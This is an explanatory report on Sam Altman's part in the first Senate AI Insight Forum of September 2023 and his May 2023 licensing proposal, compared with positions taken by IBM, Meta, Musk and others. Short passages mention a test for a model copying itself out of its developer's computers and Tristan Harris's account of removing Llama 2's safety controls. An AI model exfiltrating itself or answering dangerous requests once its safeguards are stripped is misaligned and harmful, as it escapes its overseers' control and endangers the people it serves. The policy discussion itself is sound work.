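# Sam Altman at the First Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023

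## The forum and its public record

On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then US Senate majority leader, brought 22 invited speakers and most of his fellow senators into a closed room on Capitol Hill to discuss how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. The speakers included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had set off the rush to legislate. The meeting was the first of nine closed AI Insight Forums that Schumer and three other senators held between September and December. Altman had testified to a Senate subcommittee in May that regulation was essential. His part in the September meeting is harder to establish than his part in the May hearing because the forum left no public transcript or recording.

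### Why Schumer wanted forums

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, businesses were rushing to apply similar tools, and lawmakers were asking how the technology would affect jobs and elections. Altman testified on 16 May 2023. The next day, Schumer met Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, to plan a response, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The four senators became the forums' hosts.

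Schumer announced the plan on 21 June in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Senate Democrats published the speech as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He called innovation the "north star" of his framework and gave it four conditions, whose initials spell SAFE. Security covered misuse by foreign adversaries or criminals and protecting workers from job losses. Accountability covered harm to children, racial bias in hiring and the use of artists' work without payment. "Foundations" meant democratic institutions, especially elections. Explainability meant that a user should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer rather than another, without the developer having to reveal its intellectual property. The framework set out aims rather than legislation, and Schumer mentioned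 neither licences nor a new agency in the speech.

Schumer argued that Congress needed forums because it knew little about AI and had to act quickly. In an ordinary hearing, each senator gets five minutes to ask questions, often on unrelated points, and he said the technology would be very different by the time Congress acted that way. He said even experts were not sure which questions policymakers should ask, and he wanted the experts to argue with one another while senators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and draft the laws, and the forums could only inform that work.

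### The terms of the debate

In this debate, licensing means requiring developers to have revocable government permission to build or release certain AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed such a rule shortly before the forum. A new oversight body could audit certain systems for harms before granting a licence. One way to decide which systems need a licence is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability above which the rule would apply. Such rules usually target frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time.

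With an open-source model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Such models complicate licensing because a government that withdraws permission cannot recall the copies people already have.

The voluntary commitments were non-binding safety promises that AI companies made to the White House. Seven firms signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Inquirer, *Tech giants unite for AI safety initiative*). Eight more joined on 12 September, the day before the forum. The companies promised, among other things, to test systems before release and to tell users when content was AI-generated. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and added that managing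 the risk would take new laws and regulations.

### How the day ran

Twelve of the 22 speakers ran or had helped to build technology companies. Nine were chief executives: Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Arvind Krishna of IBM, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Alex Karp of Palantir and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that promotes open-source AI. The other three were the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Bill Gates and Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The heads of the film and aerospace trade associations also attended.

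Labour sent Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of the Latino organisation UnidosUS spoke for civil rights groups. The remaining guests studied or criticised the technology: Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. (The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) describes Harris's colleague Aza Raskin as an invited speaker as well, which would make 23.)

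Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, after which Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. Senator John Hickenlooper recalled several rounds of three minutes each, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum* (2023). Three minutes allows some 400 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and even one round of twenty-two statements takes more than an hour.

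Under a schedule that reporters obtained for Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), only the four senators hosting the forum could ask questions, and the other senators could not comment either. Speakers could and did challenge one another. Schumer said afterwards that he had promised AI's critics ample time for questions and that the chief executives had answered some very tough ones.

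Press reports give the meeting's length as three hours or as six. Kang's New York Times report, *In show of force, Silicon Valley titans pledge ‘getting this right’*, describes a three-hour meeting, while VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings* describes a three-hour first session in a six-hour meeting. The plan reported in Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* explains the difference. It had two three-hour sessions with lunch between them. Schumer was to lead the first, with all 22 speakers, and Rounds the second, with deputies standing in for some of the executives. A person close to OpenAI told Axios beforehand that Altman would attend both, but this doesn't establish how long he stayed.

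The attendance figures are also consistent. Schumer said at midday that over 60 senators had come. FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* and Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record of the series, both give a figure of more than 65. Schumer's number was a round minimum, and attendance by about two-thirds of the Senate fits both figures. Because people came and went, fewer than 65 senators may have heard any particular speaker.

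### The show of hands

The best-known event of the day was a show of hands. Schumer told reporters that he had asked all the participants "is government needed to play a role in regulating AI" and that "every single person raised their hands, even though they had diverse views". The wording comes from his retelling outside the room, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. According to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), Maria Cantwell also said that everyone on the panel had raised a hand, and Cory Booker said that everyone on it believed government had a regulatory role. If these accounts are right, Altman raised his hand too, though none of the three senators singled him out.

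The agreement established very little, because Schumer asked whether government had a role but not what the role was, which systems it covered, who would enforce the rules or whether Congress needed to pass any. Someone who wanted a licensing agency could answer yes, and so could someone who wanted existing agencies to apply existing law. Schumer said the same day that some speakers had mentioned licensing and testing but "no consensus emerged yet", according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). By October he was describing the agreement even more loosely. He told the Senate that "government has to be involved on AI", which even a research grant would satisfy, according to the text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* on the second forum.

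Raising a hand also required no concession from the executives, and their companies made no significant new voluntary commitments that day. A chief executive who kept his hand down would have done so in front of dozens of senators and most of his competitors. The day before, Lazzaro (2023) had pointed out in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that many of these executives had a history of welcoming regulation in public while their lobbyists fought it in private. The unanimous response does show that nobody in the room was willing to say openly that government should leave AI alone.

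### The dispute over secrecy

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the forum but objected to its format. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* reports that she said before the event that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that would protect their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. She was worried about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. She also complained that senators had to sit and "ask no questions". This prevented her from raising her call for an investigation of Musk over his Starlink satellite service in Ukraine, although he was a few yards away.

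Hawley did not attend. He called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*) and said it should have been a real hearing. He thought the companies were the wrong people to ask. He was unlikely to think Schumer wanted too much regulation, since he had co-written the licensing plan then before the Senate.

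Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, was not at the meeting. She estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could meaningfully represent the broader public. Admitting the press would have answered Warren's objection but not this concern about who attended.

Schumer answered that he had closed the meeting so that the debate would be "unvarnished" and no one would "play to the press". He defended the guest list by pointing to the labour and civil rights leaders he had invited. Raji, a critic of the industry, acknowledged that the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be".

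The argument that privacy encouraged candour has some merit. People may speak more sharply without cameras, and attendees described real disagreement to reporters, including a challenge to Musk over the safety of Tesla's cars. But participants could still play to the press. Companies released their leaders' remarks, and several speakers talked to reporters during the breaks or afterwards. The case for candour also does not explain why senators had to keep silent, a rule that came from Schumer's separate complaint about hearings. Schumer said that later forums were likely to be public, but in December, after the ninth, Miller was still calling the series private.

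### What evidence survives

In the same week as the forum, on 12 September, Blumenthal and Hawley held an ordinary public Senate hearing on AI legislation, and anyone can read the full transcript. For the forum, by contrast, Miller wrote that the public has official statements, attendees' comments to the press and leaks.

Schumer's releases are the most reliable of these sources. They include his opening remarks as prepared and a transcript of what he told reporters, so they establish what he wanted from the meeting and how he described it. They are less reliable as accounts of other people, because Schumer needed a consensus to build a bill on and mostly left speakers unnamed. For instance, he said that "one person" had proposed spending $32 billion on innovation, and Chowdhury told reporters that the person was Schmidt.

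Some speakers published or handed out the texts they had prepared for the forum. *Written Statement of Janet Murguía* (Murguía, 2023) carries her name and the forum's date, IBM gave reporters a preview of Krishna's statement, and the press quoted from Zuckerberg's and Altman's. A prepared text is good evidence of the position a speaker or company chose to take, but it cannot show that the speaker read it out, kept to it under questioning or had time to finish. The record of these texts is also incomplete. Schumer's office gathered the speakers' statements on one page for later meetings, as in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but a title search finds no such page for the first.

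Remarks to reporters are attributed and dated, so the speaker can be held to them. But people chose those remarks for an outside audience, and they were often vague. Pichai, for example, would say only that government had a role in both innovation and safeguards. Harris and Raskin gave a fuller account of the meeting in an episode of their podcast released on 18 September. Both had attended to criticise the industry.

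Most of what is known about the arguments in the room comes from anonymous accounts. One attendee withheld their name "due to the rules of the closed-door forum", according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Such a source may misremember or pass on only the exchanges that suit them, and readers cannot tell when either has happened. The same attendee said that Krishna had spoken against licensing, a claim that is fairly safe because IBM's preview said he planned to do so. By contrast, Kang's account of Raji's challenge to Musk relies on an unnamed person who was in the room. Neither Kang nor the two AP reporters cited an unnamed source who attributed any remark in the closed session to Altman.

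## What Altman said, and the licensing proposal he had already made

Reports by Bloomberg, the Washington Post and the New York Times contain four statements that Altman made on 13 September or prepared for that day. The statements total about 65 words, and none mentions licensing. The detailed licensing plan that people associate with him comes from a Senate hearing four months earlier.

### His statements on the day

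The forum began just after 10 a.m. On his way in, Altman called it an "important and urgent and in some ways unprecedented moment", according to the Bloomberg report in GovTech's *Tech Leaders Talk AI During Closed U.S. Senate Meeting*. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Portland Press Herald, reported that he took questions about AI policy that morning while Musk posed for the cameras.

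The Post also has Altman's only recorded comment on the disputed question of open-source release. He told reporters that "some things are totally fine open source and great", but that in future there might be some that "we may not want to" release that way. "We need to evaluate the models as they go," he said. The Post did not say whether he made the comment before or after the meeting. His reasoning resembles the case for a capability threshold, since the decision to release a model openly would depend on what it can do. He did not say whether companies or a regulator should evaluate the models.

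Kang reported that Altman said after the meeting, "We all share the same incentives of getting this right." It isn't clear whether "we all" meant the AI companies or everyone in the room. The fourth statement comes from his prepared remarks: "We need government to lead, and we look forward to partnering with you."

Bloomberg also reported, citing people in the closed-door session, that Altman, Zuckerberg and Gates had "offered diverging views on the risks of open-source AI research", but it did not report what each man argued. Kang's sources said Gates was among those worried about security, and Zuckerberg defended open release, so Altman's comment to reporters suggests a position between them. The Japan Times and other outlets carried the same Bloomberg passage, so the claim still rests on one set of reporters.

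Raji told the Post that she had used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example in the discussion. The model had done well on the US medical school entrance exam, she said, but that did not make it suitable for medical use without testing in a healthcare setting. The Post recorded no reply from Altman. Bloomberg's sources said only that "nearly every hand" went up during the show of hands, so Altman very probably raised his, though this is not certain.

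None of these accounts describes Altman arguing for licensing inside the forum. He is an obvious candidate for one of the unnamed speakers who had mentioned it, but Schumer referred to neither Altman nor licensing in the transcript of his remarks outside the room. Bloomberg reported that some of the companies present had proposed licences for the most powerful models, but it traced those proposals to blog posts and White House meetings over the previous year. Altman may well have repeated his May proposal to the senators, because so little is on record that the lack of any report is weak evidence that he left the subject out.

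### The missing text

The line about government leading appears in Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, which credits the Washington Post, but the Portland Press Herald's copy of the Post report does not contain it. Miller lists two Post articles on the forum, so the line may come from the other one or from an earlier version of the same story.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rest of Altman's remarks. Its website has his written testimony for the May hearing, but searches turn up no text of his forum remarks there or on Schumer's site. Meta did post the full text of its chief executive's opening remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), labelled "as prepared for delivery".

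It is also unclear whether Altman gave the Senate a formal written statement. The organisers of the eighth forum asked participants for statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Schumer's office posted pages of statements for later forums, including *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* and *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but no such page is known for the first. Miller's list of materials for the first meeting includes Schumer's June speeches and his framework document but no speaker's statement. The later pages also have gaps, and the one for the second forum lists statements from 18 of the 21 speakers Miller recorded.

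Only one sentence of Altman's text survives, and it could fit several policies, because a government can lead by issuing licences, funding research or writing voluntary standards.

### The May 2023 proposal

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush transcript published that day, and *Senate Hearing 118-037* (U.S. Senate) is the official record. Altman did not testify to Congress again until May 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The hearing and his written follow-up are therefore the best guide to the views he brought to the forum.

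Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would create a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licences and would ensure that developers met safety standards. Those standards would focus on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release. He would also require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether a model complied.

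Altman went further in speech than in writing. In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government only to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. Registration can be much weaker than licensing, because a developer may have to tell the government about a model without needing its permission. The statement also did not propose a new agency. That idea came up when Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from a regulator, and asked whether AI needed its own agency. Altman said he would be "enthusiastic about that" and agreed that the agency should be able to revoke licences.

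Kennedy followed up in writing. In his reply of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, but again left out the agency. Licensing, however, appeared in his prepared testimony, his spoken answers and his June reply, so it was not just improvised in response to a friendly question.

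### How it would treat a large developer and a start-up

Under Altman's proposal, a company would need permission both to build a model above the threshold and to release it, because his opening statement covered "development and release". The company would assess the risks and run the required tests. One test he described to Kennedy checks whether a model can replicate itself and "exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the developer's computers. Outside auditors would compare the results with the agency's limits, which might include percentage scores on particular questions. The company would also publish its evaluation results and adopt strong security measures before release. If the company later broke the rules, the agency could withdraw its licence, and Graham pointed out that this could put a company out of business.

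A start-up with a less capable model would need no licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that he did not want to stop new companies, individual researchers or the open-source community, and that they could work under "a different framework". He told Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Small developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model could also do great harm. The exemption would depend on the model's capability, so even a small firm would presumably need a licence once its model passed the threshold.

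Altman told Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold for a licence was by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins, so it would know in advance whether it needed a licence. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. As algorithms become more efficient, developers can get the same abilities from less calculation, and Altman accepted that the limit would have to change. A start-up could then exceed the new, lower limit without spending any more than before.

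Altman preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he considered harder but more accurate. This targets the danger directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer would have to predict the model's abilities to find out whether building it required permission. He did not explain how this would work.

### What he left undefined

Ossoff asked which capabilities should count. Altman first offered to follow up later. When pressed, he named the ability to change people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or manipulation, and the ability to help create new biological agents.

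The persuasion criterion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. He told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities), not for what models could do at the time. Yet he had already told Hawley that the capacity of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. He did not say how persuasive a model would have to be to need a license, so the test might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, or exempted much stronger systems.

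The safety tests were almost as vague. At the hearing, Altman promised to send Kennedy details, and Kennedy later asked in writing for a list of the tests a model must pass before release. Altman's June reply described what OpenAI did with its own models. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the company's account of the dangers it had looked for and the safeguards it had added. He also said that an internal safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities. The company sometimes set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category, and sometimes judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

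A regulator could enforce the numerical targets but would have much more trouble with convergence, because a company and an inspector could disagree about whether the same evidence showed it. Altman acknowledged that researchers were still working on standard tests for dangerous capabilities. That is a fair explanation for the missing list, but it means that nobody had yet written the main condition of the licence he was proposing.

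To fill the gap, Altman called in his written testimony for "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organisations would develop the standards and update them regularly. He did not say who would decide if they disagreed, or who would choose and pay the auditors. When Hirono asked whether he had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, he did not choose a model. In June he listed two more open questions himself: how to define the AI models that needed a licence, and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unduly.

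### The call for an international body

An American licence would not bind a developer in another country. Marcus had suggested an international agency for AI, and Altman supported him. Altman said the United States should act first, but "to be effective we do need something global". He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent. He admitted that the idea sounded naive but thought the United States had the leverage to set standards that would give other countries reason to cooperate, because advanced models depend on a narrow supply chain for chips and only a few competitive processors exist.

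He was less definite about the form it should take. When Graham raised the problem of China, Altman replied that "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect. In his written testimony, he asked policymakers only to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

Attendees told the Post that there was some consensus at the forum on the need for an international agency similar to nuclear regulators. The Post added that Altman had "previously testified that such an agency was needed", which is a little stronger than what he said in May. The article did not say who argued for the agency at the forum, so it is unclear whether Altman did.

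### OpenAI's statement to the eighth forum

OpenAI's written statement to a later forum is available in full. On 6 December 2023 the company sent Aleksander Mądry to the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. The two-page *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) lists four priorities: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models acting autonomously. Altman had raised several of the same dangers in May, when he spoke of persuasion, biological agents and models that copy themselves.

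The difference is who would act on the results. Mądry wrote that OpenAI would set thresholds that would trigger changes to its own security, development and deployment, with advice from an internal group. He presented the work as one way to meet the voluntary commitments of July 2023. He did not mention licensing, a new agency or independent audits.

This omission does not prove that OpenAI had dropped the May proposal. Mądry, who ran an internal safety team, wrote that he wanted to describe the company's approach to safety. Still, Miller lists regulatory bodies and risk thresholds among the subjects discussed at the eighth forum, so a request for licensing would have been relevant there. The statement also cannot replace Altman's missing remarks, because a different person wrote it almost three months later for a meeting on a narrower subject.

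## How other attendees' positions compared with Altman's

The speakers at the forum disagreed about licensing, open-source models, which part of government should regulate AI, and which dangers to tackle first.

### Whether to license models or regulate their uses

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, was the clearest opponent of licensing. IBM's published position matches the anonymous account of what he argued in the room. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported the company's three tenets in full: regulate AI risk rather than algorithms, make those who create and deploy AI liable for harm, and support open innovation, "not an AI licensing regime". IT-Online published a version of the same text that urged Congress to act.

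Under IBM's approach, which it calls precision regulation, the rules depend on how a model is used. Montgomery (2023), testifying for IBM beside Altman in May, gave police work and credit applications as examples of high-risk uses. She wanted robust testing of AI systems in such areas and a requirement that the organisations deploying them keep monitoring and retesting them. Krishna made the same case two weeks before the forum, in an interview published by Lokmat Times as *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech* (2023).

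If a bank used a fairly simple model to decide who gets a loan, IBM's plan would impose duties on the bank, while under Altman's the model would probably fall below the capability threshold and need no licence. If a laboratory wanted to train the most capable model in the world, Altman's plan would require permission before training began. IBM's rules would have little to apply to before the model's release, because nobody would be using it yet.

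The best argument for Krishna's position is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and specialised regulators already understand those settings. He still held this view in an interview that PYMNTS (2026) dates to 5 May 2026. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said banking regulators "were always going to regulate the use case of it". The best argument for licensing is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and criminals will ignore rules about use. Some of the dangers Altman described in May 2023, such as a model copying itself out of the developer's computers, could also arise before release.

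Senators Blumenthal and Hawley came close to proposing a law that covered both uses and models in the framework they announced the week before the forum. *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Tolentino, 2023) lists its main parts: an independent oversight body that would issue licences, company liability for harms, transparency rules, protections for consumers and children, and a national security and trade regime for AI models and hardware. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that companies would need licences for "high-risk" systems. IBM therefore agreed with the two senators about liability but not about licences.

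Microsoft had endorsed licensing. Its president, Brad Smith, and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, praised the framework at the senators' hearing on 12 September. Both companies' chief executives attended Schumer's forum the next day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told Bloomberg that he would not support a "heavy-handed" regime, partly because members of Congress did not fully understand the technology.

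### Whether licences would protect large firms

Critics of licensing argue that it invites regulatory capture. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and audits over many customers, while a start-up may have to pay before it has any. Large companies also know the most about the technology, so a new agency would probably turn to them for help writing the tests. Altman's testimony gave some support to this worry, because when Senator Kennedy asked which tests a model should have to pass, Altman described what OpenAI already did.

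In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the Senate subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, the series in which Altman testified, and found that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Critics made the same point about Schumer's guest list in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

The exemption for small developers that Altman proposed in May answers the charge for start-ups with modest models. It is a weaker answer for start-ups that want to compete with OpenAI, because they would have to exceed the exemption's threshold to do so.

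The charge came up again in December at the eighth forum, where attendees told Miller that the room had quickly rejected it. That rejection is weak evidence against the charge, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had people there. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who attended the same meeting, gave better evidence. Schumer had asked everyone for their probability of an AI catastrophe, and Russell said that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. If AI companies were exaggerating the danger to win protective rules, one would expect those people to give higher estimates. Hawley's position also complicates the critics' argument, because he called the forum's guests monopolists but co-wrote a licensing plan.

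Opponents of licensing had commercial interests too. Rules on use would apply mostly to the organisations that deploy AI, many of them IBM's customers. Krishna supported liability for developers, which he said probably didn't make him "very popular amongst everybody". But he acknowledged in the same interview, *IBM CEO*, that IBM's legal exposure was limited, partly because it mainly built models for other companies. Each company favoured rules it could accept, so their motives are weak evidence of whether licensing would entrench OpenAI. That depends more on where the threshold is set and who writes the tests, and Altman had left both open.

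### A new agency or the existing ones

Elon Musk was the most prominent supporter of a new regulator. "The key point was really that it's important for us to have a referee," he told reporters during a break. According to Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises*, he wanted a federal department of AI that would work like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but he did not elaborate. The FAA approves an aircraft design before the plane can carry passengers, which resembles licensing, whereas much of the SEC's work is making companies disclose information to investors.

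Musk compared the debate to the one over seat belts, which he said carmakers had opposed for a very long time even though the data clearly showed that the belts saved lives. He told Roll Call that government should start with a group to study the technology, and only then propose rules, hear industry's objections and work towards a consensus.

Other speakers preferred to rely on existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not license products. Schumer reported this split without naming anyone on either side, according to the Washington Post article in the Portland Press Herald. A new agency could build expertise in general-purpose models, which span the jurisdictions of existing regulators. But creating one would require an act of Congress, and the Post noted that Congress had not passed a comprehensive law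 on data privacy, social media or competition in technology in the previous five years. Existing agencies could start sooner. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* called for lawmakers to focus on enforcing existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and competition.

Opinion outside the forum was also divided. Patlan and colleagues summarise a summer 2023 poll of 213 computer science and engineering professors, in which 37 percent thought a federal AI agency would be the best regulator, 22 percent preferred a global organisation or treaty, and 16 percent supported regulation by Congress. After the forum, the US Chamber of Commerce proposed an office within the Commerce Department, smaller than a federal agency, to coordinate AI policy and look for gaps and overlaps.

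Altman had supported a new agency in May, but no report shows that he did so at the forum. Patlan and colleagues, describing reactions to the meeting, quote him as calling AI development "something that we need the government's leadership on". They do not say when or where he said it, and the remark doesn't favour either side.

After the morning session, Schumer said that "some people mentioned licensing and testing" but that no consensus had emerged. Axios (2023) reported that the afternoon session would go deeper into regulatory questions such as licensing, so attendees may have discussed it more fully then. However, Roll Call's account of Schumer's second briefing mentions only health care and worker displacement. The anonymous attendee who described Krishna's opposition also noticed broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. Altman had asked for independent audits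 in May, so that proposal may have had more support than the licence.

### Open-source models

Mark Zuckerberg's case for open models is the best documented position of the day because Meta published his prepared remarks. He gave four arguments and presented them as a judgement about the technology of the time. "We're not zealots about this," he wrote, adding that Meta did not release everything openly.

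He first argued from national advantage. Other countries were also building open models, he said, and the next best one came from Abu Dhabi. If the world was going to adopt an open model as its standard, he wanted American companies to supply it and to work with their government on important issues. This is a serious argument against an American ban on open release, since a ban would not stop developers elsewhere, but it is a weaker argument against testing models before release.

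Zuckerberg also argued that Meta could make its models safer by choosing the training data, having people inside and outside the company probe for weaknesses, and training the model further to behave well. Cloud companies could then add filters to the versions that "most people will actually use". This would leave some use unfiltered, because a person who wants to misuse a model can download the weights and run them without the filters.

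He next drew an analogy with ordinary software, where experts generally consider open code more secure because more people can inspect it, find its faults and share the repairs. The comparison is only partly sound. Outside researchers can study an open model and find problems that its developer missed, but the developer cannot make everyone install a repaired version, and someone who wants the faulty one can keep it.

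Zuckerberg wrote that open release "democratizes access" and helps smaller businesses compete. This is probably his strongest point against a licensing scheme like Altman's, because a start-up that can build on a free model depends less on the few companies able to train one. IBM took a similar view. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, his October statement on President Biden's order, Krishna called open innovation the best way to address potential safety concerns.

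Attendees told Kang that Bill Gates and Anthropic's Jack Clark worried that open models could create security risks, but neither man's reasoning is on record. Kang did report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all said that open release could let outsiders get past a model's safeguards and spread misinformation and other toxic material. OpenAI had therefore already expressed more concern than Altman did in his mild comment to reporters.

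Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told the room that his team had cheaply removed the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 and that the model had then answered dangerous requests. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information on the internet, according to two anonymous people who spoke to the Post. The Center confirms that Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world" what was safe.

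Harris's demonstration, if accurate, showed that a determined person could remove Meta's safeguards. Zuckerberg did not contest this but disputed whether it mattered. Settling that question would require measuring how much more the model helped a person than a search engine could, and neither side reportedly offered such evidence.

Zuckerberg's one condition was that Meta would reconsider open release if AI systems came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every area. He did not say how anyone would recognise that point or who would decide that Meta had reached it.

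In July 2025 Zuckerberg seemed to be acting on the promise when he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a possible sign that the company would scale back its open releases.

By August 2026 he was emphasising a different danger, saying in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discussed. He argued that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors. Meta announced that it would resume opening some of its models, and its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

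He had not clearly broken his promise, since Meta was opening only some models and he had never defined the condition. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, but Meta's policy moved towards caution and then partly back, so capability alone does not explain the changes. Competition from other countries, the first argument in his 2023 remarks, seems to have mattered at least as much.

Altman's and Zuckerberg's stated positions were similar in September 2023, because both accepted that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. But Zuckerberg assumed that open release was right until something changed, and he left that decision to Meta. Altman wanted someone to evaluate each new model.

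### Which harms come first

Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt both raised existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future, according to an anonymous attendee. Musk also warned publicly of a "civilizational risk" when he spoke to reporters outside. No comparable public remark by Schmidt that day has turned up. One person heard Musk say inside the forum, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off." Kang noted that he had called for a moratorium on developing some AI systems while pursuing AI projects of his own.

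Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, told the Post that she had tried to offer a counterweight to this. Much of the talk about risk was about AI working too well for its makers to control, but she was more concerned about systems that work badly, especially when the errors fall mostly on people whom the training data leaves out or misrepresents. She made the same point when she challenged Musk about Tesla's Autopilot, a product already on the road. According to the person who described the exchange, he did not respond.

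The labour speakers also focused on the present. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, told the forum that workers feared AI would "make our jobs worse, make us earn less", according to an excerpt she gave the Post. She criticised the Hollywood studios with the head of their trade association in the room. Three months later, in *AFL-CIO President Shuler’s Remarks Drafted for Delivery*, Shuler (2023) recalled that she had also asked companies to involve workers during the technology's research and development.

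Shuler brought the forum an account from Ed Stackhouse, who rated the output of Google's search and AI systems. According to his union, the CWA, his account was about how Google's working conditions affected the quality and reliability of AI-generated search results. This linked labour policy to safety, since people need adequate time and conditions to check a model's answers properly. Meredith Stiehm, who led the western branch of the Writers Guild, asked for legislation to protect writers, according to WGA's *Writers on the Line* (2023). Her members were on strike at the time, partly over AI.

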